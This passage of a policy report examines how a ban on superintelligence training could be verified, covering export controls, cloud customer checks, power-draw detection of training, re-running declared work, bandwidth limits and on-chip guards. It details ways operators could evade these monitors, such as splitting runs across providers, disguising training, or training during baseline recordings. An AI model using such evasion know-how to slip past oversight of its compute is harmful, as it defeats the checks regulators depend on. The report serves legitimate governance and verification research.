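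A limit of 758 H100s is low for slowing China's largest companies. That many chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, or six training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1. The limit is high for a halt, because the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days.

There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its users. BIS considers these less of a threat. But a company can use the same chips to train a recommender and later a language model, so a data centre relying on the exception has to know what its customer is training as well as who the customer is.

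In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step. But BIS wrote it as an export control, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States, which a Chinese company may still be able to rent.

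The two bills would address that gap differently. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access itself, including access to chips in American data centres. The Cloud Security Act, which Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced, would let providers report suspected misuse to Commerce. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need to do the right thing", according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That could help a provider that fears a lawsuit for disclosing customer information. But a provider could also stay silent to keep a profitable customer, so voluntary reports are a poor way to find large training runs.

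### What a provider can see without reading customer data

To bill a customer, a cloud provider has to know how many chips they rent and for how long. These figures limit the size of any training run the customer could have done on those chips. A hundred H100s working at their peak eight-bit rate for 30 days can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so a customer who rented no more than that cannot have reached 10²⁴, whatever the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a fuller version called compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do, lets others verify the record, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

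When a customer has rented enough chips for a large training run, network traffic can help show whether one is happening. In training, hundreds or thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results. In inference, small groups of chips can answer different users separately, and the traffic to and from the outside world is mostly short pieces of text.

Power use can also help identify training runs. A training run usually keeps its chips busy day and night, with regular dips when they pause to synchronize or save a copy of the weights. Demand for a chatbot tends to be higher while its users are awake.

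The provider can do all this without opening a customer's files, but it works best on customers who are not trying to mislead the provider. A customer could alter the pattern of work by running it less efficiently. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model runs inference during training to produce large numbers of answers. Scher and Thiergart think classifying work from power use and similar measurements would be difficult if the opponent were a state. They consider it more feasible if inspectors could examine the code for a while and learn what each kind of work looks like at that site.

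An export official often doesn't need to know whether a customer is training a model or running one. If Alibaba is renting 5,000 H100s without authorisation, the official has grounds to act either way, unless the recommender exception applies.

### The price of a banned run, and what happens when a customer splits it

At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the smallest run that MIRI's draft would ban takes:

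10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 280,000 H100-hours

Rental prices vary with the provider, the contract and demand. At $3 an hour per H100, within the range cloud companies have charged since 2025, the run would cost about $830,000. Buying the thousand H100s that could finish it in 12 days would cost about $31 million. Even if rental prices doubled, a medium-sized company could afford the run, although it would also have to pay for staff, data and failed attempts.

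A provider that received this order would probably notice it. The customer could instead divide the work equally among several providers.

| Number of providers | H100s at each for 12 days | FLOP at each | Bill from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10²⁴ | $830,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10²³ | $83,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 10²² | $8,300 |

If a customer splits a training run across ten providers, each provider sees an ordinary order for 100 chips. If the law required reports only on runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, none of the providers would report anything. Banks have the same problem when customers split a large cash deposit to stay below the reporting limit, so they look for related deposits as well as large ones.

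Splitting a run is harder than splitting a deposit because the ten groups of chips have to keep their versions of the model synchronized. Ordinary training methods exchange too much data for this to work well over the internet, but newer methods exchange much less. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality. A year later, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread over three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, and a run sixteen times larger might not go as smoothly, but a provider can no longer assume that a large run will stay in one building.

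The exchanges would leave some trace in network traffic. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so if each site sent out a full copy every hour, its provider would see that much data leave each time. A hundred H100s serving users, each producing a thousand word fragments a second, would send out about 1.4 gigabytes of text an hour. The customer might compress the updates to reduce the traffic. Companies also move large files for innocent reasons, so heavy traffic would justify questioning the customer but would not prove a violation.

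Finding the whole run therefore depends on pooling reports from different providers. Each provider would report the customer's identity, its beneficial owners, the number and type of chips, and the dates to a single agency. The agency would add up the chip-hours of all customers with the same owner. It would also have to track the total over time, since 100 H100s at a single provider would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months.

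The reporting limit also has to be far below the size of a banned run. If providers reported every job above 10²² FLOP, all ten in the example would report, and a customer would need more than a hundred providers to avoid being reported. But a limit that low could produce an enormous number of reports. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents provide about 130 billion chip-hours a year, enough for some 47 million jobs of that size. The real number would be much smaller because large companies use many of the chips for long-running work, but the agency would still have to sort through many harmless jobs to find a few suspicious ones.

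Hidden ownership is again the weak point. If ten companies that appear unrelated place the ten orders, Commerce can connect them only through something they share, such as a director, a source of payment or the timing of their work. It could also miss any part of the run that the customer placed with a provider not subject to American law.

The rules in force do not create a pool like this. The closest thing is the list of remote users that accompanies an H200 licence application. BIS could compare the lists from different exporters, but they name the expected users without recording what those users later do. The November rule's idea of linked data centres might cover a run split across several sites, but if only the customer knows the sites are working together, each operator may honestly believe it is below the limit.

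### Who the customer is, and what the customer trains

Export enforcement mainly requires knowing who a cloud customer is, whereas enforcing a ban mainly requires knowing what the customer trains, even if the customer is an American company that conceals nothing. The same rental can therefore be acceptable under one and forbidden under the other.

| Rental | American export rules | MIRI's draft |
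|---|---|---|
| An American developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in Texas | No licence | Ban |
| Alibaba answers users' questions with an existing model on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Licence for the chips | Permitted at a monitored site |
| A Chinese company trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP on 700 H100s in Japan | Below the November limit | Ban |

A treaty inspector would learn little from identity checks on the largest customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are already known to rent vast numbers of chips. The checks would also miss the models that Google trains on its own chips, because there is no outside customer to identify.

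KYC records could still help enforce a halt by connecting the parts of a divided run to one developer and showing whom to prosecute. They would also let a national regulator check a developer's own account. If a company said it had trained a model with 10²³ FLOP but its cloud bills showed ten million H100-hours, the regulator would have good reason to ask what the rest of those hours were for.

A rival government could not rely on these records alone, and Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors also have ongoing physical access to the chips at first.

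### Privacy, cost and customers who go elsewhere

A list of large cloud orders would reveal which companies were about to train new models, and a competitor would pay well to see it. Governments could also misuse information about who rents computers. One reply is that providers would report only what they need for their own billing and identity checks, and nothing about the contents of a model or its data. This is persuasive for a limit like BIS's 758 H100s, which few private individuals will ever reach, but less so for a halt. With a reporting limit of 10²² FLOP, providers would have to report an $8,300 job, which many university laboratories could afford. An agency could reduce the harm by deleting reports on customers who stay far below the banned size, but it would have to keep the reports long enough to notice training runs spread over several months.

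Thorough checks are proportionally more expensive for small orders. If investigating a customer's owners costs $1,000, that is about 0.1% of an $830,000 order but 12% of an $8,300 one. The provider probably investigates the larger customer anyway before extending credit. For the smaller order, the cost is enough to discourage customers or drive them to a provider that asks fewer questions. A sensible scheme would use quick automatic checks for small orders and save the full investigation for customers whose combined orders were growing.

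A serious objection to the January 2024 proposal was that American providers might lose business to foreign clouds, since it applied only to them and their resellers. A customer in Brazil who didn't want to answer the questions could have gone to a European company with the same Nvidia chips. This objection is weaker against the November rule, which applies to the chips regardless of who owns the data centre. To avoid that rule, a Chinese customer would have to find a provider that uses Chinese chips or is willing to break American rules.

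Much of the cost therefore falls on countries that hoped to host Chinese customers. Restrictions on providing computing power to Chinese companies may affect Thailand's 750-billion-baht programme of new data centres, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand's 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline to the Test* (2026). Washington has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and new licence requirements. Some operators may respond by serving Chinese customers from separate halls filled with Huawei chips. An American strategist might accept this because chips that Huawei sends to Thailand are unavailable in China, but Huawei would gain foreign customers.

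Under a halt, customers would gain less by moving, because every member would have to apply the same limits and MIRI's draft would keep AI chips out of states that refused to join. The remaining danger would be a member that formally kept the rules but let its providers stop questioning customers.

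## Checking what the chips are computing

A company can still break a ban on superintelligence using registered chips in a known data centre. Under MIRI's draft agreement, it could use 100,000 H100s all day to answer people's questions, but it could also use them to complete a banned training run in about three hours. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are computing, whereas export officials usually don't.

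Article VII of the draft, on "chip use verification", would require members to accept continuous on-site checks at every declared cluster. It lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips, and outside measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It also lists operators' declarations of their work, and re-running some of that work to check the declarations. The Coalition Technical Body would choose among these methods and could also limit how fast chips calculate or exchange data.

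Other plans rely more on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans, of which seven use on-site inspectors, four use mechanisms on the chips, and four use measurements taken outside the chips.

### Inspectors and the power switch

An inspector in a data centre cannot tell from the racks and cables what the chips are computing. Inspectors could find out by reading the code, which requires no new technology, but the code and model weights may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart compare them with the location of nuclear weapons. Inspectors and cameras are more useful for protecting the other checks, by making sure that nobody removes a chip, adds a cable or tampers with a sensor.

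A permanent presence of this kind has precedents. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from over 1,400 cameras and has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

If the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. A shutdown is easy to verify, but *The Closing Window* (2026) describes it as a last resort because it would end the economic benefits of inference and make restraint much more costly.

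Article VII also allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Governments would probably insist on this. But a rival would be most suspicious of these sites, so the automated checks there would have to be the most reliable.

### Telling training from inference by electricity

In inference, data passes forward through the model to produce an answer. Training also runs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. These extra steps alter how much power the chip draws from moment to moment. In 2026, researchers ran three trials to test whether an inspector could detect training from signals such as power draw, including when the operator was trying to hide it.

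*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tests whether readings that Nvidia chips already produce can reveal training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They used this data to train a program to recognise training, and it was right 98.2% of the time. They then devised 20 families of ways to disguise training and tested the program on each family after training it on the others. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but against the hardest disguises it ranged from 43% to 87%.

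A dishonest operator might also forge the chip's own readings, because they pass through software that the operator controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Weight updates were the clearest sign of training.

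They also tested four disguises, each on a program that had been given examples of only the other three. The program caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of them. For the fourth, which mixed a light form of further training with ordinary inference, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a disguised run would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

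Both trials taught a program to recognise training, so it may miss training that is disguised in a way nobody has thought of. In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current drawn by an H200 during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this method in their survey, but Kimpson found no earlier trial that used signals from outside the chip.

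The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the method depends on a first recording that covers all permitted work and nothing else. If inspectors leave out some permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which reveals the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may classify later training as normal and raise no alarm.

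These are strong results for equipment that could go into existing data centres, but the trials were small. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, and did not test the monitor against an operator who studies it and adjusts the disguise. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight data-centre chips. At Kimpson's false-alarm rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once, but nobody has shown how well this filtering works across a whole data centre.

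### Re-running samples of declared work

An operator can also keep a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work, as in Shavit's proposal from 2023. For a training run, this includes the data, the settings, the random seeds, and copies of the weights saved along the way. An inspector picks a segment between two saved copies, repeats the training from the first, and compares the result with the second. Checking a few segments takes far less computing power than repeating the whole run.

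The number of checks depends on how small a lie inspectors need to catch. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* records at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of the records were false. But 0.1% of a year's computing on 100,000 H100s running at half their peak rate is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for three banned runs. To have the same chance of catching a single banned run in a year, inspectors would need about 10,000 checks, assuming that each record covers an equal amount of work.

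The same AI calculation may not give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to allow small differences, but not differences large enough to hide a false report. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP but uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of this. An operator who overstated the repetition could hide other work in the difference.

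The inspector also needs somewhere to repeat the declared computation. Neither government would want its model weights in the other's data centre, so they would need a shared facility that both trusted not to leak. The facility could be designed to report only whether the declaration was true. Building one that satisfies both countries' intelligence services may be harder than designing the test.

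An operator could also leave a job out of the record. To catch this, Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Their device would compute hashes of all traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The inspector would keep the fingerprints, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspector could choose a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to the shared facility for re-running.

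The design uses optical splitters that let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so the two governments would not have to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues have written a specification but have not built the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it difficult to get the results of a secret training run out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. Inspectors would still have to make sure that no untapped cable left the site and no radio was hidden there.

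### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could slow the connections between chips to make training impractical, rather than trying to detect it. This would target training because chips that train one model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate users.

Scher and Thiergart worked through an example using Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. In it, the chips are grouped into pods of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. The weight updates that each pod computes take up two bytes per weight, or about 812 gigabytes, and in ordinary training each pod has to send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds. For inference, they estimate that a pod needs only 85 kilobytes of text a second.

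| Use of the pod's outside link | Data per second in each direction |
|---|---|
| Inference with text | 85 kilobytes |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Training with newer low-communication methods | 13.1 megabytes |
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |

Ordinary training transfers about 1.5 million times as much data as inference. Scher and Thiergart assume that less frequent exchanges, as in DiLoCo, and compression could each reduce traffic a hundredfold, which would lower the ratio to about 150. The proposed limit would still make such a run about 100 times slower. But another hundredfold reduction in traffic would remove most of this protection, which is one reason MIRI's draft restricts research into distributed training.

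A developer might instead divide the model itself between pods, so that each handles some of its layers. The pods would then send each other less data than if they exchanged changes to all the weights. Even so, Scher and Thiergart calculate that under their limit a large model would process about 12.5 word fragments a second, compared with 2.6 million when Meta trained Llama. If compression made this a hundred times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training.

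The limit has practical drawbacks. Loading Llama into a pod at 125 kilobytes a second would take 75 days, so operators would need brief periods of supervised fast access. The link might be too slow for images and video. The limit could also be less effective against reinforcement learning, since generating answers needs little communication.

A pod of 128 chips is also too large for MIRI's training limits. Working alone, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days, and in nine days it could exceed the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of an existing model. Scher and Thiergart chose the size for efficient inference, not to fit those limits. Pods of 16 would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and can still run Llama, though probably less efficiently. Inspectors could allow larger pods if they also monitored the chips' power supply.

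### Putting a guard beside the chip

All these methods require people or equipment around the chips. An on-chip mechanism would instead let the hardware report on its own work. The best-developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure holding an AI chip, its memory and a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which acts as a guard.

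The guard monitors the instructions and data that enter and leave the AI chip. It could count FLOP, compare the contents of memory with the declared work, or encrypt data so that only approved chips could read it. It would sign its reports with a secret key. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the key's deletion, and the chip's owner could no longer produce valid reports. The enclosure could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. This mechanism would be independent of the guard so that nobody could trigger it remotely, although separate proposals would let regulators shut chips down remotely.

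Ansari compares FlexHEG with two other designs. The first spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and stops working without a valid licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they lack a shared protective enclosure. The second, cheaper design uses the performance counters that Nvidia's chips already have. Ansari considers it the weakest option against a hostile owner, because the counters are meant for finding faults and the owner can reach them through firmware. FlexHEG is easier to protect physically, but nobody has established how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a guard.

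For a treaty, the harder problem is getting both governments to trust the same device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that experts could check an existing design's software and circuit plans, but probably couldn't check its physical defences as thoroughly, so the two sides might have to develop those together. Someone could also compromise the factory, tamper with devices inside a known data centre, or move a powerful model to chips that lack the device. Inspectors would therefore have less work with FlexHEG, but would still be needed.

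### How ready the methods are

The table compares Scher and Thiergart's estimates with Ansari's from April 2026, though the categories do not match exactly. Ansari uses "near-term" for methods that need engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" for plausible methods that have no working prototype.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart: feasibility and development time | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
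| Switching chips off | High, under 1 year | Not rated |
| Power and similar signals | High, under 2 years, if inspectors first record permitted work | Deployable with cooperative operators, near-term with hostile ones |
| Bandwidth limits through network equipment | High, under 1 to 2 years | Near-term |
| Re-running training | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Requires R&D |

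When Ansari published these ratings, he noted that nobody had systematically tested whether an operator could fool a program that classifies workloads. The three trials have since begun to test this, and their results support the more hopeful ratings for power measurements. Progress on the other methods is less clear.

On-chip mechanisms would arrive last. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years before enough chips had them. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart suggest a faster route, in which engineers design a guard and enclosure in under two years and fit them to existing chips. For an agreement that began in 2027, the realistic choice would be inspectors, cameras, power sensors and restricted network links.

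### When running existing models becomes part of the danger

Every method so far is easier because the main task is to detect training. Scher and colleagues could focus the agreement on training because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that waiting would make monitoring harder, and perhaps impossible.

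Since then, models have taken over a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude's research judgement also appears to have improved. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched a human researcher's choice of the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

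These figures call for some caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and people still supervised that work. Leading a quarter of the work also does not mean causing a quarter of the progress. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

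Even a modest speed-up matters under a halt, because the halt depends on a shortage of researchers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Models could replace some of the lost labour. Unlike human researchers, they are easy to copy, and nobody could count on them to report a secret project.

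Testing a model's ideas would still take chips, but perhaps not many. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of them. MIRI's draft would not require a cluster of that size to be registered. The checks would not stop secret research, but they would slow it, because some important ideas work only at large scale and a group that wanted to use a new method in a registered data centre would have to show inspectors its training code.

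The August 2025 premise therefore no longer looks reliable. Monitoring training is still necessary because building a much more capable model will probably require a large training run, but it would not detect the use of existing models to invent better methods.

### What watching inference would add

Power sensors are little help with this problem. A chip may draw similar power whether a model is explaining a recipe or designing a training algorithm, so an inspector would have to look at the content. Scher suggests running automatic classifiers on all prompts, answers and tool use, and calling in a person only when they flag possible forbidden research. AI companies already screen for some dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks they could fairly easily add AI research to the list, but that it would be very difficult to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening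 covered everything.

Cankaya and colleagues' scheme would need a lot of storage, because operators must keep the data behind every fingerprint for as long as the agreement requires. They estimate that each word fragment a chatbot sends separately comes with about 200 bytes of packaging. If 100,000 chips each produced a thousand fragments a second, the site would have to store about 1.7 petabytes (1.7 million gigabytes) a day. The text itself would make up only about 2% of this, so better packaging could considerably reduce the storage needed.

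Privacy would be harder to protect if monitors read users' prompts. Power measurements reveal that a chip is running a model, but prompts can contain medical questions, business plans and political opinions. Scher warns that governments could misuse monitoring for repression or to suppress legitimate research. Automatic screening would keep most conversations from human readers, but users would have to trust the software and the rules for referring conversations to a person. People doing forbidden research would try to make it look harmless, and screening strict enough to catch them would flag more innocent users.

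An alternative is to let chips run only approved models that cannot do advanced AI research. This would intrude less, because inspectors would need to know which model was running but would not need to read its conversations. However, nobody can reliably show that a model lacks this ability, and current hardware and software make it difficult to prove which model a chip is running. Scher compares the approach with the digital locks on films and software, which have a poor record. The restriction could also block some existing models that MIRI's plan was meant to leave available.

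Either approach would need much wider coverage than monitoring for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart cite test results in which 16 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B produced about 1,000 word fragments a second, or 86 million a day. Sixteen chips are too few to do much banned training, but they can run a capable model continuously without appearing on MIRI's register. To control inference, the coalition would have to find clusters that the draft deliberately leaves alone, or keep the weights of models capable of AI research from reaching those clusters.

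## Turning national export enforcement into treaty verification

A government that wanted to verify a ban on superintelligence in 2027 could build part of the system from existing export enforcement. American officials already license chip exports, trace the owners of foreign buyers and require the operators of some data centres abroad to identify their customers. The table compares these measures with what a ban would need.

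| | American system in December 2026 | What a ban needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported advanced chips, but not those in American data centres | Every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents, in every member state |
| Who holds the information | BIS, exporters and manufacturers | A joint body, with the United States and China each able to check it |
| What the information shows | Location, buyer and some large cloud customers, but hardly ever the use | Location, connections, and the kind and size of the work |
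| Who can act | The US government | A joint body that neither country controls alone |

Some national export enforcement could carry over to a treaty unchanged. MIRI's draft agreement uses the same formula as BIS to rate chips, so nobody would have to classify them again. Nvidia and the server makers know who first bought their products. Investigators would still trace the people behind shell companies, and officials could keep refusing licences for North Korea and Iran.

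Other parts would need to change. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips, but under a ban that record would have to be compulsory and include serial numbers. BIS's limit on rented chips, about 758 H100s, would have to fall steeply. Location checks that can distinguish Malaysia from China would need enough precision to identify individual buildings. Foundries, which now have to ask who designed certain chips, would have to count every AI chip they finish.

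National export enforcement lacks the other parts of a treaty verification system. Export law does not give any agency a list of the AI chips in American data centres, and BIS cannot demand Huawei's sales records. Officials rarely learn what licensed chips are used to compute. Chinese officials have no right to check any of this information, so they would have to trust a rival's word even if the American records were perfect.

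### The argument for reuse

In Appendix B of MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take before any agreement exists. The first is to find out where AI chips are, including those in nonpublic data centres, and how smugglers move them. They also call for research into on-chip mechanisms that could verify where a chip is and what it is being used for, a group of US agencies to speed up location checks, monitoring through cloud providers, and hotlines between American and Chinese officials.

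An official who only wanted to stop smuggling would ask for most of the same things. Export enforcement could therefore fund the early work and train the people who do it while neither government is ready for a treaty. It would also show how people try to cheat because, according to Rehman, the Chip Security Act would have exporters report failed checks and tampering to BIS.

Other items on the list, such as telling other countries where large data centres are and not building covert ones, make sense only for a treaty. Scher and colleagues also want advanced chip development and supply chains to stay in a small group of countries. That would make a ban easier to enforce, but it could make a treaty harder to reach, because China will probably support one only if China belongs to the group.

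Appendix C describes how governments might get from these steps to the full agreement. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, track chips and declare some of the data |
| 2 | Set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems and data centres, and announce major training runs in advance |
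| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways of verifying chip use |
| 4 | Put the agreement into force |
| 5 and 6 | Solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, then build it safely |

The yearly reports in the second stage would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but not model weights or algorithms. Neither government would have to give up any chips or stop any training runs before the third stage. This makes the first two stages easier to accept, but it also means they would not slow AI development.

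### Chips for Peace

An older proposal would use export controls as a bargaining tool. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, took the name from Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to help spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, wanted the United States and its democratic allies to lead a group of states that would make three commitments:

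- Each member would hold its most advanced AI systems to common safety standards.
- The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members, through cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash.
- Members would jointly keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members, mainly by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing.

A country would get chips as long as it followed the rules, but could be expelled and lose its supply if it broke them. O'Keefe thought the allies could enforce this because they contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

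A central organisation would publish standards, and each member would write them into its own law, so no international agency would regulate companies directly. To catch members that failed to do so, the organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would review each other, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Powerful members would also use their own intelligence services. American politicians would probably accept this more easily than MIRI's draft, because American officials would still give the orders to American companies.

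The scheme would also fill one of the gaps in the table. Each member would monitor the largest cloud computing users on its territory to enforce safety standards at home, so the United States would need records of American customers as well as foreign ones. BIS has some experience attaching conditions to chips, since its H200 licences require buyers to check their customers. Making a licence depend on how safely the buyer's country develops AI would be a larger step.

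Unlike a halt, O'Keefe's plan would let members keep building more capable models as long as they met the standards, and O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows what all of those standards should be. The plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government building advanced AI for its own military would have more reason to regulate itself leniently. Sharing benefits could also backfire if a country collected chips or model weights and then left.

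The largest gap is China. O'Keefe left open whether only democracies could join, but warned that the plan would be much weaker without China if China built its own chip supply chain. China has since moved closer to building one.

### What chip controls do to Chinese trust

Critics of reuse can argue that export controls undermine the cooperation a treaty would need. Controls aimed at China give Chinese officials reasons to distrust American hardware, buy from Chinese suppliers, and see verification as another way to contain their country. The backdoor accusations against Nvidia's H20 are one sign of this.

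Asia Times cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Nvidia had delivered none, because Beijing had urged companies to put domestic chips first. If China turns down chips that Washington has already approved for sale, it is unlikely to make safety commitments to get them.

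This is a serious but not fatal problem for a bargain like O'Keefe's. Beijing would want to support Huawei even if it trusted Nvidia completely, so its decision reflects industrial ambition as well as suspicion. Chinese companies also rent and smuggle American chips in large numbers, which suggests they still want them. Blackwell chips or ASML's best machines might be worth more to Beijing than the H200. But as Chinese production grows, Washington has less to offer, and American sales records cover a smaller share of China's chips.

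There is also some evidence that Chinese officials treat offers of cooperation as containment when the offers come with new restrictions. One example is the commerce ministry's hostile reply to Amodei's September essay. But the ministry was answering a company's chief executive, and it might respond differently if the US government offered mutual inspections.

Both governments have also eased export controls as concessions in trade talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, an expert forum on the May 2026 summit, notes that the United States had eased some chip controls and that China had suspended its own controls on rare earths until November. This shows that governments can trade controls for concessions, but it also gives each side reason to doubt that the other would keep a promise about chips through the next trade dispute.

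Supporters of reuse can reply that rivals have verified agreements before without trusting each other. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control agreements while competing for nuclear dominance and for sales of nuclear power technology in developing countries. Even without chip controls, Chinese officials would not accept an American company's word about what its chips were doing. The controls deepen this distrust, but inspectors would need equipment that both sides could check with or without them.

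Chinese statements about AI safety are also friendlier than those about chips. In November, Xi Jinping said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published an analysis that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Both statements are general, and a government can favour human control of AI without wanting foreign inspectors in its data centres.

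On balance, the objection is strong against any plan to ask China to join an American system. It is weaker against reusing what American officials have learned, such as how to time signals, trace resellers and count chips, because those methods would work just as well in equipment that the two countries built together.

### What governments handed over in earlier agreements

O'Keefe and MIRI both draw most on nuclear safeguards as a model. States give the International Atomic Energy Agency information about their nuclear material and let its inspectors in, but they keep their power stations and their own regulators. The agency's board did not approve a model protocol letting inspectors look for undeclared material and interview the people who run a site until 1997, 44 years after Eisenhower's speech. O'Keefe warns that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop. A ban on superintelligence,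 however, would need the power to search for undeclared chips almost from the start.

START I is closer to the relationship between the United States and China, because two rivals with similar weapons checked each other directly. Besides exchanging site diagrams in secret, the American and Soviet governments shared telemetry, the measurements a missile sends back during a test flight. Scher and colleagues consider the telemetry exchange an especially useful precedent for checking what chips compute, because each government let the other see how a secret weapon performed without handing over the weapon. Both governments kept command of their remaining missiles and continued to watch each other by satellite.

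During the Cold War, Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. O'Keefe suggests that Chips for Peace could begin as a modern CoCom and later add procedures that limit how far a powerful member can act alone. A modern CoCom would help Washington work with the Netherlands and Japan to control exports of chip-making machines. But CoCom gave the countries it restricted no records and no vote, so a new version that excluded China would be the kind of arrangement Chinese officials already complain about.

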